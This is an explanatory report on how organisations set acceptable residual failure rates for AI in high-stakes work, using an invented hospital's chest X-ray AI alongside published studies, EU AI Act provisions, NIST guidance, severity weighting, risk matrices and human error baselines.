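# Setting acceptable failure rates before deploying AI in high-stakes work

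## What a residual failure rate is and who must judge it acceptable

An AI system that reads medical images, steers a car or decides benefit claims will make some mistakes, however careful its design and however many checks surround it. Its residual failure rate is how often it still fails, per case or per hour of use, after all safeguards are in place. If those mistakes can injure people or deprive them of their rights, the organisation using the system has to decide how high that rate may be before deploying it, because afterwards the mistakes will already have affected people. The acceptance criterion is the rule or limit the organisation sets before testing.

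A failure is a wrong output. Harm is what then happens to a person, and often nothing does. If an AI overlooks an old, healed rib fracture on an X-ray, the patient probably loses nothing; if it overlooks a small tumour, the patient may lose the months in which surgeons could have removed it. Severity is how bad the harm is, and a severity weight is a number saying how much worse one kind of failure is than another. Exposure is the number of occasions on which a failure could happen: films read, miles driven, claims decided. Residual risk puts these together. It is the harm to be expected from the remaining failures, and for one year it comes to

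residual risk = N × (p₁ × s₁ + p₂ × s₂ + …)

where N is the year's exposure, each p is the residual failure rate for one kind of failure, and each s is the average harm from one failure of that kind. A system can therefore do more damage with no change at all in its failure rate. Double the number of films and the expected harm doubles.

Article 3 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, also defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity (see the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two international standards. ISO 31000 defines risk as any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, good or bad, while ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it as the probability and severity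 of harm to people. A hospital's finance office working from ISO 31000 could record a missed savings target as a risk and a saving as an opportunity. Guide 51's narrower meaning is safer for decisions about patients because it keeps financial effects separate from injuries.

### Rates and their denominators

A failure rate of one in a thousand can't be used to judge safety until we know whether it means a thousand hours, a thousand X-ray films or something else. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) gives the aviation limit for a safety-critical function such as flight control as a failure probability of no more than 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, per working hour. Comparing that with a rate per X-ray film requires knowing how many films make up an hour of use and what a failure does in each case.

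The choice of unit can also make a system look safer than it is. Suppose a self-driving system crashes once every 100,000 hours. That is one crash every 2 million miles on city streets at an average of 20 miles an hour, and one every 6 million miles on motorways at 60. The hourly rate doesn't show this threefold difference. In medicine, a failure rate per X-ray can similarly understate the risk to each patient. A patient who has three chest X-rays in a year, each with a 1% chance of a miss, has about a 3% chance of at least one miss if the failures are independent. If the system fails each time because of the same unusual feature in the patient's chest, the chance of at least one miss stays closer to 1%, but a patient with that feature has all three X-rays misread.

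### Misses and false alarms

A reader of X-rays can overlook disease that is there, which is a miss (or false negative), or flag disease that is not, which is a false alarm (or false positive). Sensitivity is the share of diseased films that the reader flags. Specificity is the share of healthy films that the reader clears. Take 1,000 films, 100 of which show disease, and a reader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%:

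| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Reader flags the film | 90 | 45 |
| Reader reports it normal | 10 | 855 |

The ten misses are 1% of all films, 10% of diseased films, and about 1.2% (12 per 1,000) of the 865 films that the reader reported as normal. All three figures are correct, so a salesperson could quote the 1% and a critic the 10%.

The last of these rates also depends on how common disease is among the patients. Suppose the same reader works at a chest clinic where 300 of every 1,000 films show disease, and reads them with the same sensitivity and specificity as before. The reader now misses 30 diseased films and clears 665 healthy ones, so 43 of every 1,000 "normal" reports are wrong instead of 12.

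Many image-reading systems compute a score for each film and flag the film when the score passes a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Someone has to choose the cut-off, and the choice depends on the consequences of each kind of error.

### An invented hospital group

In a hypothetical case, a hospital group wants an AI to issue final "normal" reports on chest X-rays without a radiologist reading those films. Radiologists would still read the films the AI does not clear. The AI would report 20,000 films a year as normal. On such films, radiologists miss something in 15 per 1,000 and the AI in 10 per 1,000. The radiologists' figure is the human baseline, the measured failure rate of people doing the same task under the same conditions.

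Over a year the radiologists would miss something on 300 films (20,000 × 0.015) and the AI on 200 (20,000 × 0.010). A false alarm does little harm here, because it only sends the film to the radiologist who would have read it anyway. So the AI would make a third fewer of the errors that matter and would free the time radiologists spend on 20,000 films.

This looks like a reason to deploy, perhaps a strong one, but the later steps of the decision could still change that. The AI's 200 misses may include worse ones than the radiologists' 300. The figure of 15 may come from radiologists working in conditions unlike the hospital's, and the figure of 10 may come from a test too small to support it. Both figures also count misses only among films reported as normal. They leave out the diseased films that the AI correctly passed on, so nobody can calculate the AI's sensitivity from them.

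Requiring zero misses would not help the hospital group choose between the AI and its radiologists, because neither meets that standard. If the group turns the AI down because it misses 10 per 1,000, the films return to people who miss 15. An AI could reach zero misses by flagging every film, but then it would clear none and the radiologists would have to read them all, as before. Zero is still a sensible goal for engineers to work towards. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, adds that an organisation that tries to remove all risk may use scarce resources in the wrong places, since some failures will happen regardless.

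### What the law asks for

The AI Act places its main duties on the provider, the organisation that builds a system, and lighter ones on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The main provision on residual risk is Article 9(5), which applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, consolidated to 27 July 2026, both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The provision sets no numerical limit, but because it covers each hazard separately, a provider cannot use a good average to justify one intolerable hazard. The provider must also reduce risks by design "in as far as technically feasible", control those that remain, and inform deployers about them.

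The sentence about acceptability does not specify who judges it. VDE, the German electrical engineering association, reads the article as giving that task to the provider, who may not place the system on the market if the remaining risk is unacceptable. Article 9(8) limits the provider's freedom a little by requiring tests against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance, so the provider cannot choose the pass mark after running the test. Article 9(3)
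limits the assessment to risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce. That seems to exclude how quickly a hospital's radiologists get to the films that the AI has not cleared.

None of this is binding yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published on 24 July, postponed them because technical standards and the national bodies that would assess systems were late. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products, such as medical devices, that are covered by the laws listed in Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

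The X-ray AI would be a medical device, so the high-risk rules would start to apply to such systems in August 2028. A system already in service by then comes under those rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The amended Act also requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where product law already protects people well enough that parts of Articles 9 to 15 need not apply. The law firm Taylor Wessing, in *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), written before the amendments became law, expected the pending revision of medical device law to settle which set of rules takes precedence. In the meantime, device law's own test of residual risk applies.

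In the United States, NIST is more open about leaving the number to others. Its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which it defines as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. NIST says tolerance depends on the context and the use, and that organisations should follow any limits their sector or the law already sets. Where there are none, they should define a reasonable tolerance themselves. If a system's risk is unacceptable, development and deployment should stop until the risk is under control.

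### Who decides and who bears the risk

The provider of the X-ray AI decides what the system is for, how to train it and which cut-off it ships with. The provider also judges whether the residual risk is acceptable under Article 9 of the Act. Article 15 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires those instructions also to describe foreseeable circumstances that could lower the accuracy and, where appropriate, to report how the system performs on particular groups of patients.

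The hospital group decides whether to use the AI, at which sites, on which patients, and what happens to the films that the AI does not clear. Its legal duties as deployer mostly concern how it uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, it must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and suspend its use if there is reason to think that it presents a risk. Article 26 does not require the deployer to judge for itself whether the residual risk is acceptable.

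This gap matters because the provider's judgement may not carry over to the hospital. NIST warns that deployers may not recognise that their own use brings risks the developer did not foresee. This can happen without any misuse. In the chest clinic example, a provider that tested on routine outpatients could honestly declare 12 wrong reports per 1,000 "normal" ones, while a hospital with sicker patients would get 43 from the same software. Only the hospital knows who its patients are, so the provider's approval cannot serve as the hospital's own acceptance criterion.

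Patients bear the risk but have no part in the decision. NIST defines risk tolerance as the organisation's readiness to bear risk, but states in the same text that residual risk falls directly on users and affected people. If the AI clears an X-ray that shows a tumour, the hospital group may face a claim for damages, but the patient is left with a missed tumour. The Act does little to involve patients in the decision in this case. It requires certain deployers, mainly public bodies and private providers of public services, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. It also requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them. Both duties apply to the uses listed in Osborne Clarke's copy of Annex III, so they don't cover an X-ray AI that comes under the Act as a medical device. Other laws, such as those on consent or data protection,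 may partly cover such cases.

### The value judgement in every limit

Suppose the hospital group knew for certain that its AI misses something on exactly 10 films per 1,000. Its board would still have to decide whether 10 is too many. One board might refuse, because having a radiologist recheck the least certain films would catch some of the 200 misses and seems worth the radiologists' time. Another might accept, because the radiologists could spend the freed hours on scans of patients who are already ill. The boards would disagree even though both had the correct rate. The rate itself also depends on value judgements, because somebody decided which overlooked findings count as a miss and whether a healed fracture counts the same as a tumour. The parity rule, under which an AI system may be used if it does no worse than people, rests on a value judgement too. It takes the human error rate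 as its limit, which assumes that the present level of human error is acceptable.

Levy and Perl propose separating the decision about what failure rate is acceptable from the measurement of the system's actual rate. A competent authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs over which it must hold, which they call a normative act. Statistical tools then compute an upper bound on the system's true failure rate, and the system passes or fails depending on how that bound compares with the published limit. Even a hospital board with no such authority above it would benefit from this separation, because it stops engineers from settling a moral question by default and stops managers from relaxing the limit once they have seen the results. But a single probability limits how often a system fails, and it limits harm only if whoever chooses it has already considered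 how severe the failures could be.

*Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) argues that a risk is not acceptable just because the provider has done everything it can. The paper is about robots that keep learning after release, whose failures to act in line with human values nobody can fully prevent. It compares the problem to building a playground, where children will fall whatever the builder does, so the builder limits the height and softens the ground until a fall is rarely serious. The risk that remains after every available measure may still be more than society will accept, in which case the robot should not be released. The paper requires that the residual risk be limited and justified, and that its assessment stay open to revision. For the hospital group, justifying the risk means being able to give a reason for accepting the 200 missed films other than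 the effort spent on avoiding them.

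## Listing the failures and weighting them by severity

A hospital group that knows its AI will miss something on 200 films a year still doesn't know how much harm to expect, because the 200 could be healed fractures or early cancers. It has to go through the failures kind by kind. The usual procedure has five steps, and makers of medical devices follow much the same order under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risk:

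1. List the ways the system can fail in its intended use.
2. Trace each failure to the harm it could do to a person.
3. Put each harm in a severity class that has a written definition.
4. Estimate how often each kind of failure happens, per case or per hour of use.
5. Multiply each frequency by the severity weight of its class, and add up the results.

The total is the residual risk, with the severity weights standing in for the average harm from each kind of failure.

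### Finding the failures

The obvious failure for the X-ray AI is overlooking disease. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) describes others that are easier to forget. A report can describe the X-ray correctly and still mislead. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal, but an AI that receives only the image has no basis for recommending one. False alarms may bias the radiologist who reads the X-ray next. Radiologists who see only the X-rays that the AI has not cleared may tire faster, because those X-rays are harder to read, and may lose practice at recognising a normal chest.

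Nash and colleagues also point out that "normal" has no agreed definition. Some studies count any chronic change as abnormal, while others allow minor findings. The hospital group has to settle this before it counts anything, since an overlooked old scar is a miss under the first definition and a correct report under the second. (In the United Kingdom the matter is still hypothetical, because the rules on medical radiation require a human to sign each report.)

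Omissions are easy to leave off the list because nothing on the page looks wrong. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, physicians and two language models wrote ward-round records for patients with acute poisoning. The physicians made 1.38 errors per record, and the models made 2.31 and 2.56. Most of the difference came from omissions by the models, which fabricated no more than the physicians did. *IatroBench* (2026) scores six models separately for harm by omission and harm by commission, which means giving harmful advice. Average omission scores ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while no model averaged more than 0.61 for commission.

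Looking only for known kinds of error would miss unfamiliar ones. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, studied AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. They used AI models to search the notes eleven times for specific kinds of error, then a twelfth time without specifying what to look for. One failure they found fitted no published category. A clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately withdrew the suggestion, but two of the three scribes recorded the splint as applied. After release, users can report failures to add to the list. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, analysed feedback from healthcare providers and found that the safety problems mainly concerned medication and treatment, though they could not establish the size of the risk.

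The second step, tracing a failure to its harm, can change how important the failure looks. In one of the consultations that Fox and colleagues used, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe's note recorded an aspirin allergy. The error is small as text, but the patient had chest pain, and a doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

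### Weighting the hospital group's misses

Suppose the invented hospital group sorts its expected misses into three classes and gives them weights of 1, 10 and 100. Per 1,000 films reported as normal, the figures are:

| | Minor (weight 1) | Serious (weight 10) | Critical (weight 100) | All misses | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 10 | 4 | 1 | 15 | 150 |
| AI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 244 |

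The radiologists' total is 10 × 1 + 4 × 10 + 1 × 100 = 150, and the AI's is 4 × 1 + 4 × 10 + 2 × 100 = 244. The AI makes a third fewer errors but does about 60% more harm. Over a year of 20,000 films, it would make 120 fewer minor misses and 20 more critical ones.

The weight of 100 is arbitrary, but the result hardly depends on it. Both readers make four serious misses, so those cancel whatever their weight. The AI makes six fewer minor misses and one more critical miss, so it is worse if a critical miss counts more than six times as much as a minor one, and better if it counts less than that. The board can leave the exact weight open and decide only whether it would accept one more overlooked tumour in exchange for six fewer overlooked healed fractures, which most boards probably would not.

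### The Danish study of 2024

The pattern in the invented example also appears in a real study. *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2024) tested a commercial AI tool on chest X-rays from 1,961 adults at four Danish hospitals, all from the first twelve days of January 2020. Two chest radiologists, who did not see the AI's output, labelled 1,231 of the films as remarkable (showing something that matters) and 730 as unremarkable. The tool gave each film a probability of being remarkable. The researchers then tried different cut-offs and counted what the AI and the hospitals' original radiology reports had missed.

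A third radiologist graded each miss without knowing whether the AI or the report had made it. According to *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, a miss was clinically insignificant if the radiologist would mention the finding but expect no action, and clinically significant if action should follow. It was critical if the radiologist would phone the referring doctor at once, check whether someone had already acted on the finding, or state in the report that the patient needed follow-up imaging.

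The original reports caught 87.2% of the remarkable films and missed 158. With the AI set to the same sensitivity, it also missed 158, but not the same mixture:

| Misses among 1,231 remarkable films | Insignificant | Significant | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology reports | 100 (8.1%) | 44 (3.6%) | 14 (1.1%) |
| AI at equal sensitivity | 80 (6.5%) | 51 (4.1%) | 27 (2.2%) |

The AI made 20 fewer insignificant misses, 7 more significant ones and 13 more critical ones, so in effect 20 misses moved to a worse class. Any weights that rise with severity therefore give the AI the higher total. For example, weights of 1, 10 and 100 give 3,290 against 1,940. However, only the difference in critical misses was statistically significant, and a single radiologist graded the misses.

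Plesner and colleagues suggest that the AI made worse mistakes because it lacked information. They explain in Health Imaging's *AI rules out abnormal findings on chest X-rays, significantly reducing workloads* that radiologists adjust their reading to the patient's circumstances and earlier images, which the AI tools available then did not receive. For example, a radiologist who overlooks a faint shadow may know that the patient came in with a sore rib. If this explanation is right, an AI with access to the patient's record might make a different mix of errors, and the 2024 result would not apply to it.

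The AI missed much less at stricter settings. HCPLive's *AI Tool Can Rule Out Unremarkable Pathology on Chest X-Ray* lists 1, 12 and 24 missed films at sensitivities of 99.9%, 99.0% and 98.0%. The single miss at 99.9% was critical, a barely visible rib fracture that the radiology report had also missed, so the critical-miss rate at that setting was 0.08%. At 99.0% it was at most 1.0%, the rate for all 12 misses together. At 98.0% the AI also missed a tumour and a possibly misplaced catheter, so the critical-miss rate was at least 0.2%. It was at most 1.1%, the radiology reports' own rate, which the AI did not exceed at any sensitivity of 95.4% or higher.

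The AI became less useful as its sensitivity rose. It cleared 52.7% of the unremarkable films at the 98.0% setting, 47.1% at 99.0% and only 24.5% at 99.9%. The miss rates at these settings are shares of remarkable films. If we instead count misses per 1,000 films that the AI reported as unremarkable, as the invented hospital group does, the three settings give about 59, 34 and 6. The first two are high because these were mostly older hospital patients, nearly two-thirds of whom had remarkable films.

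### Larger X-ray trials since then

Plesner and colleagues worked with stored films and asked for a test in live conditions. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) came closer to one in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*. For twelve months they ran a silent trial of a different commercial AI, which read 63,083 chest X-rays at five National Health Service hospital sites in the United Kingdom without influencing anyone's care. The AI called 12,422 films normal, and expert reviewers found 31 clinically significant misses. The researchers report this as 0.05% of all films, which is equivalent to 0.25%, or 2.5 per 1,000, of the films that the AI called normal.

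A British evaluation of another product, ChestLink, supports the same conclusion. According to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, clinicians had reported abnormalities on 426 films that the software classed as normal, and 15 of these disagreements (0.15%) were clinically significant.

These rates are encouraging, and they come from far more films than the Danish ones. But "clinically significant" is a single class here, so the figures don't show how many of the 31 or the 15 misses were critical, which we need to know for the weighted comparison. In the trial by Storey and colleagues, the reviewers also looked only at films on which the AI and the radiologists disagreed, so a tumour that both overlooked would not be counted.

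### Grading the errors of language models

Researchers have also begun to grade language models by potential harm. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents the most detailed attempt, a benchmark called NOHARM. It consists of 100 cases in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for advice, plus ten reworded variants of each. For every case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more is a harm of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less is a harm of commission. The harm is more severe the further the rating is from the middle of the scale, but an error counts as severe only if all three physicians agree.

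The current version covers systems tested as recently as June 2026. The systems' advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Wu and colleagues also scored a policy of doing nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was safer than no advice. They warn against reading the percentages as rates of injury in real clinics. The scores assume that a doctor follows the advice as if it were complete, and the automatic grader often counted an action as omitted when the system had only implied it.

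Patients also ask these models questions directly. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which proposes grading harm with a jury of several language models, cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which four models gave unsafe answers to between 5% and 13% of 222 patient questions.

Errors by AI scribes reach patients differently, because a clinician is supposed to correct the draft first. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians at a Californian health system checked 356 drafts of their own notes and graded each error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk if nobody corrected it). Omissions appeared in 18% of the notes and invented content in 11.5%. Most errors were mild or moderate, but 19 notes (5.3%) had an error graded 4 or 5.

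Fox and colleagues found much worse results when they tested three commercial scribes, which wrote 565 notes on the same 142 consultations. At least one verified failure appeared in 31.3% of the notes, and the researchers graded 476 of 617 failures as critical. That proportion overstates how often scribes' errors are critical, because two rounds of filtering had removed most of the trivial errors before grading. "Critical" also meant only that an error could plausibly change clinical action or safety, and many such errors would have counted as "significant" in the Danish X-ray study. A hospital that combines a failure rate from one study with a severity weight from another can easily overcount or undercount serious failures because the studies define their labels differently.

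The measured frequency of a failure depends on how strictly someone counts it. Fox and colleagues had an AI model review the same candidate errors twice, changing only the instructions. It confirmed 9.3% of them under the strict instructions and 79.0% under the lenient ones. To keep differences in grading from distorting the comparison, the hospital group must have the same graders apply the same written rules to the AI's misses and the radiologists' misses, preferably without knowing which is which.

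Average quality scores are a poor substitute for listing failures and weighting them by severity. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, blinded clinicians at a Dutch hospital gave both kinds of summary the same median total, 14 out of 15. Yet both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and only 85.3% of the AI's. The review *Beyond accuracy and time saved* points out that averages conceal how bad the worst errors are.

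### Where the weights come from

The most common source of severity weights is a panel of clinicians, who can rank harms fairly reliably. The NOHARM physicians' ratings fell within three adjacent points of the scale for 95.5% of the actions they judged appropriate or inappropriate. It is harder to decide how many times worse one harm is than another. NOHARM weights mild, moderate and severe harms at 1, 8 and 24. Wu and colleagues didn't get these weights from the panel, but tried many combinations and chose the lowest weights at which the ranking of the models stayed stable. That is a sensible way to rank models, but it doesn't establish that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

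Taylor and colleagues deducted 0.2 points for each grade of severity, so a grade 5 error, the most severe, lowers a note's score by only five times as much as a grade 1 error. A note with an imminently dangerous fabrication can still score 3 out of 4. Nineteen notes had an error graded 4 or 5, but only 11 notes scored below 3, so at least eight notes with such errors scored 3 or more.

Neither scheme was designed for X-rays, but trying them on the invented hospital group shows how much the choice matters. The second row of the table takes grades 1, 3 and 5 from the scale of Taylor and colleagues:

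| Weights (minor : serious : critical) | Radiologists | AI | Less harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 (a plain count of errors) | 15 | 10 | AI |
| 1 : 3 : 5 (as in Taylor and colleagues) | 27 | 26 | AI, barely |
| 1 : 8 : 24 (as in Wu and colleagues) | 66 | 84 | Radiologists |
| 1 : 10 : 100 | 150 | 244 | Radiologists |

A second source of weights is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which health economists use to compare treatments. One year in full health counts as 1, and a year in a state that people value half as highly counts as 0.5. If patients lose 2 QALYs on average from a critical miss and 0.01 from a minor one (about four days of full health), the critical miss gets 200 times the weight. Because these weights are measured in QALYs, the hospital can compare them with the QALYs that a scanner or another radiologist would add. Setting them requires evidence on how a delayed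 diagnosis affects patients, and that evidence is often limited. They also give a missed tumour less weight in a patient of 85 than in one of 40, because the older patient has fewer years to lose. People disagree about whether this is reasonable, and some find it offensive.

The third source, decision-curve analysis, weighs misses against false alarms. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced it in 2006. It starts from a question that clinicians can answer: how likely must disease be before they would act? Suppose a hospital would send a film to a radiologist if the chance of disease were at least 5%. At exactly 5% it is indifferent between sending and not sending, so a 5% chance of preventing a miss must be worth as much as a 95% chance of wasting a reading. One miss is then as bad as 95/5 = 19 wasted readings. For a threshold probability p, the method calculates

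net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

where n is the number of films, TP the number of diseased films flagged and FP the number of healthy films flagged.

In the earlier example, the reader flagged 90 of the 100 diseased films and 45 of the 900 healthy ones. At a threshold of 5%, the net benefit is 0.090 − 0.045/19 = 0.088. Sending every film to a radiologist gives 0.100 − 0.900/19 = 0.053 (if the radiologists then miss nothing), so using the reader as a filter is better. At a threshold of 1%, the exchange rate is 99 to 1, and the net benefit is 0.0895 with the filter and 0.0909 without it, so the filter is slightly worse. The two options tie when one miss is as bad as 85.5 wasted readings, because the filter avoids 855 wasted readings but misses 10 diseased films. A decision curve plots the net benefit across a range of thresholds, so people who disagree about the exchange rate can each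 see which option is better at the rate they prefer.

The same reasoning applies to the British silent trial, where the AI cleared about 400 films for each clinically significant miss. A hospital that accepted this trade to save radiologists' time would be treating one such miss as no worse than having radiologists read about 400 films. But the basic method gives every miss the same weight, so it can't replace severity classes.

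All these methods turn value judgements into a number, and critics fairly object that the number then looks like a measurement. But a plain count of errors also contains a value judgement, because it gives every miss the same weight, and that judgement is harder to see. It is better to publish the weights before testing, along with how far they would have to change to alter the ranking. A patient representative unfamiliar with QALYs can still argue about whether one critical miss is worse than six minor ones.

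### Risk matrices

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of numerical weights. The matrix is a grid with bands of frequency along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each cell has a colour, usually green for an acceptable risk, amber for one that needs attention and red for an unacceptable one. A matrix is quick to fill in and doesn't require precision that nobody has, but it can rank risks in the wrong order.

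Suppose a failure is classed as rare if it happens at most once per 1,000 films and frequent otherwise, and as minor if its severity weight is 10 or less. The matrix marks rare minor failures green and frequent minor ones amber. A failure that happens 0.9 times per 1,000 films and has a weight of 9 is green, with an expected harm of 8.1 per 1,000 films. One that happens 1.1 times and has a weight of 1 is amber, with an expected harm of 1.1. The hospital would spend its effort on the second failure, although the first does about seven times as much harm. Tony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that when the more severe failures are also the rarer ones, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Failures in medicine and aviation often follow that pattern.

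Wide bands can also hide the one difference that matters, because a band running from 1 to 10 per 1,000 puts the radiologists' one critical miss and the AI's two in the same cell. Splitting an entry can also lower its rating. If somebody replaces "missed tumour" with five entries for tumours in different parts of the lung, each may drop into a lower frequency band and turn green, even though the system hasn't changed. A weighted sum stays the same however finely the hospital divides the list. A matrix is still useful for a first sorting, when frequencies are known only to within a factor of ten, but it is too coarse to choose between the AI and the radiologists.

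### Whether small gains can pay for a death

Adding everything up also has a drawback, because enough small improvements can outweigh a catastrophe. A later version of the X-ray AI might make no minor or serious misses, but 1.4 critical misses per 1,000 films. Its total would be 140, below the radiologists' 150, so on the total alone the hospital should use it. Over a year, 28 patients would have a critical miss instead of 20. In the total, the 200 minor and 80 serious misses that other patients are spared outweigh the eight extra critical ones, but the eight patients gain nothing from that, and some of them may die.

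Defenders of the sum reply that hospitals make such trades whenever they divide staff between a cancer clinic and a fracture clinic. Refusing ever to trade serious misses against critical ones also has odd results, because the group would have to reject a system that prevented thousands of serious misses but added one critical miss in ten years.

The usual compromise is to keep the weighted total and add a separate cap on the most severe failures. The hospital group might require a weighted total no higher than the radiologists' and no more than one critical miss per 1,000 films. Whatever the weights, the present AI exceeds that cap at two per 1,000, and the imagined later version exceeds it at 1.4. Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act has a similar structure, covering the risk from each hazard as well as the total risk.

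A cap on critical misses gives providers a reason to dispute how errors are classified, since a system with too many critical misses can pass if its provider persuades the graders that some were only serious. The definitions of each class therefore need to be fixed before the test, and the graders should not know which reader made the error. Critical misses are also rare, so a test must include many films to show that a system stays under the cap.

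Once the hospital has chosen a cap, though, it can use it to set the AI's cut-off. At the Danish hospitals, a cap equal to the radiology reports' rate of critical misses would have meant running the AI at a sensitivity of at least 95.4%, well above the reports' 87.2%. At 98.0% sensitivity, the AI could have cleared 385 unremarkable films. A cap strict enough to require the 99.9% setting would have cut that number to 179.

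## Measuring how often people fail at the same task

A hospital group can't compare an AI with its radiologists until it knows how often the radiologists fail, and few hospitals know this. They count the films their radiologists read, but a missed tumour may come to light months later, at another clinic, or never. Anyone who wants a human baseline has to go looking for errors, and the result depends heavily on how they look. For chest X-rays that radiologists reported as normal, published studies imply anything from about 2 misses per 1,000 films to 142. (Whether the human rate should then serve as the limit for the AI is a separate question.)

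### Incident reports and chart reviews

Hospitals already ask staff to report mistakes, so incident reports are the easiest source of a baseline to obtain, but they leave out most errors. *Hospitals did not capture half of patient harm events* (2025), from the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, checked whether hospitals had recorded harm events that the office had already identified. According to TechTarget, the hospitals had missed 49% of the events, which occurred in October 2018, compared with 86% in a 2012 report. Those figures cover all of a hospital's surveillance systems. Voluntary reports alone pick up only about 4% of the adverse events that reviewers find with triggers, according to a 2016 review by Hibbert and colleagues cited in *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool*. A trigger is a clue in a patient's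 record, such as an abnormal laboratory value or a blood transfusion, that prompts a reviewer to read the whole record.

Diagnostic errors are especially likely to go unreported. A nurse who gives the wrong drug may soon notice the label, but a radiologist who overlooks a nodule doesn't know there is anything to report. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* (2025) adds that colleagues still tend to blame such errors on a physician's skill or intellect, which discourages physicians from admitting them. In *A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals*, diagnosis and assessment made up 0.8% of incident reports but 16% of the incidents that reviewers found in the charts of patients who had died. Some of that gap may arise because patients who die are not typical.

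Suppose the invented hospital group relied on voluntary reports that captured 4% of its radiologists' misses. It would record 0.6 misses per 1,000 films instead of 15. The AI missed 10 per 1,000 in a careful test, so its miss rate would look about 17 times as high as the radiologists' when it is actually a third lower.

Chart review finds more, but it takes experts' time. *Identification of diagnostic discrepancies as a quality assurance measure in emergency medicine* (2026) notes that an emergency department may see 100,000 or more patients a year, too many to follow up every diagnosis. Triggers such as an unplanned return within 3, 7 or 14 days narrow the search, but they also bias it by leaving out errors that show up later, such as a missed tumour that causes no symptoms for a year.

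### Second readings

Auditors can instead ask another radiologist to read films that the hospital has already reported. The second radiologist should not see the first report, because seeing the word "normal" may make them less inclined to disagree.

Kaviani, Kalra and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency of Missed Findings on Chest Radiographs (CXRs)*, collected 2,407 chest X-rays that radiologists at three Indian and five American sites had reported as normal. Two chest radiologists, with 14 and 17 years of experience, independently searched every film for nine kinds of finding, scored the importance of each from 1 to 5, and resolved disagreements together. They found something unreported on 342 films (14.2%). Many of the findings were minor, such as old scars and calcified nodules. In the paper's results, 273 of the 410 missed findings scored 3 (borderline importance) or above, although the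 abstract gives a higher count. Both readers co-wrote the study and knew they were looking for other people's misses, so they may have searched harder than a radiologist does on an ordinary shift.

*Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues, 2024) covered ten times as many films with far less reading. It examined 25,104 routine chest X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre in the Netherlands. One program looked for abnormalities on the films, another extracted findings from the radiologists' reports, and the software flagged the 5,289 films on which the two differed. A radiologist employed by the software's vendor reviewed these in about three seconds each on average and picked out 47, or 0.2% of all the films, with unreported findings that could affect the patient's outcome. The hospitals' own radiologists confirmed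 the findings on 35 of them (0.1% of all the films), mostly lung nodules.

This 0.1% is a lower bound on the miss rate. Nobody reread the other 19,815 films, so anything that both the AI and the radiologist overlooked was not counted. The method could also miss an error when a radiologist described a nodule but wrongly called it harmless, because the report and the AI would then agree that a nodule was present. The confirmed rate was more than twice as high at the cancer centre as at the general hospital, so a single "human error rate" hides a difference between workplaces even within one study.

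### Seeded cases and enriched test sets

In a seeded test, testers slip cases with known answers into people's ordinary work without telling them which ones they are. Airports do this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. The method measures how people perform at their usual speed and with their usual fatigue. It is harder to arrange in a hospital, because an invented patient needs a plausible history and earlier images, and somebody must withdraw the report before a doctor acts on it. Seeded cases also reveal only the kinds of failure that the testers thought to include.

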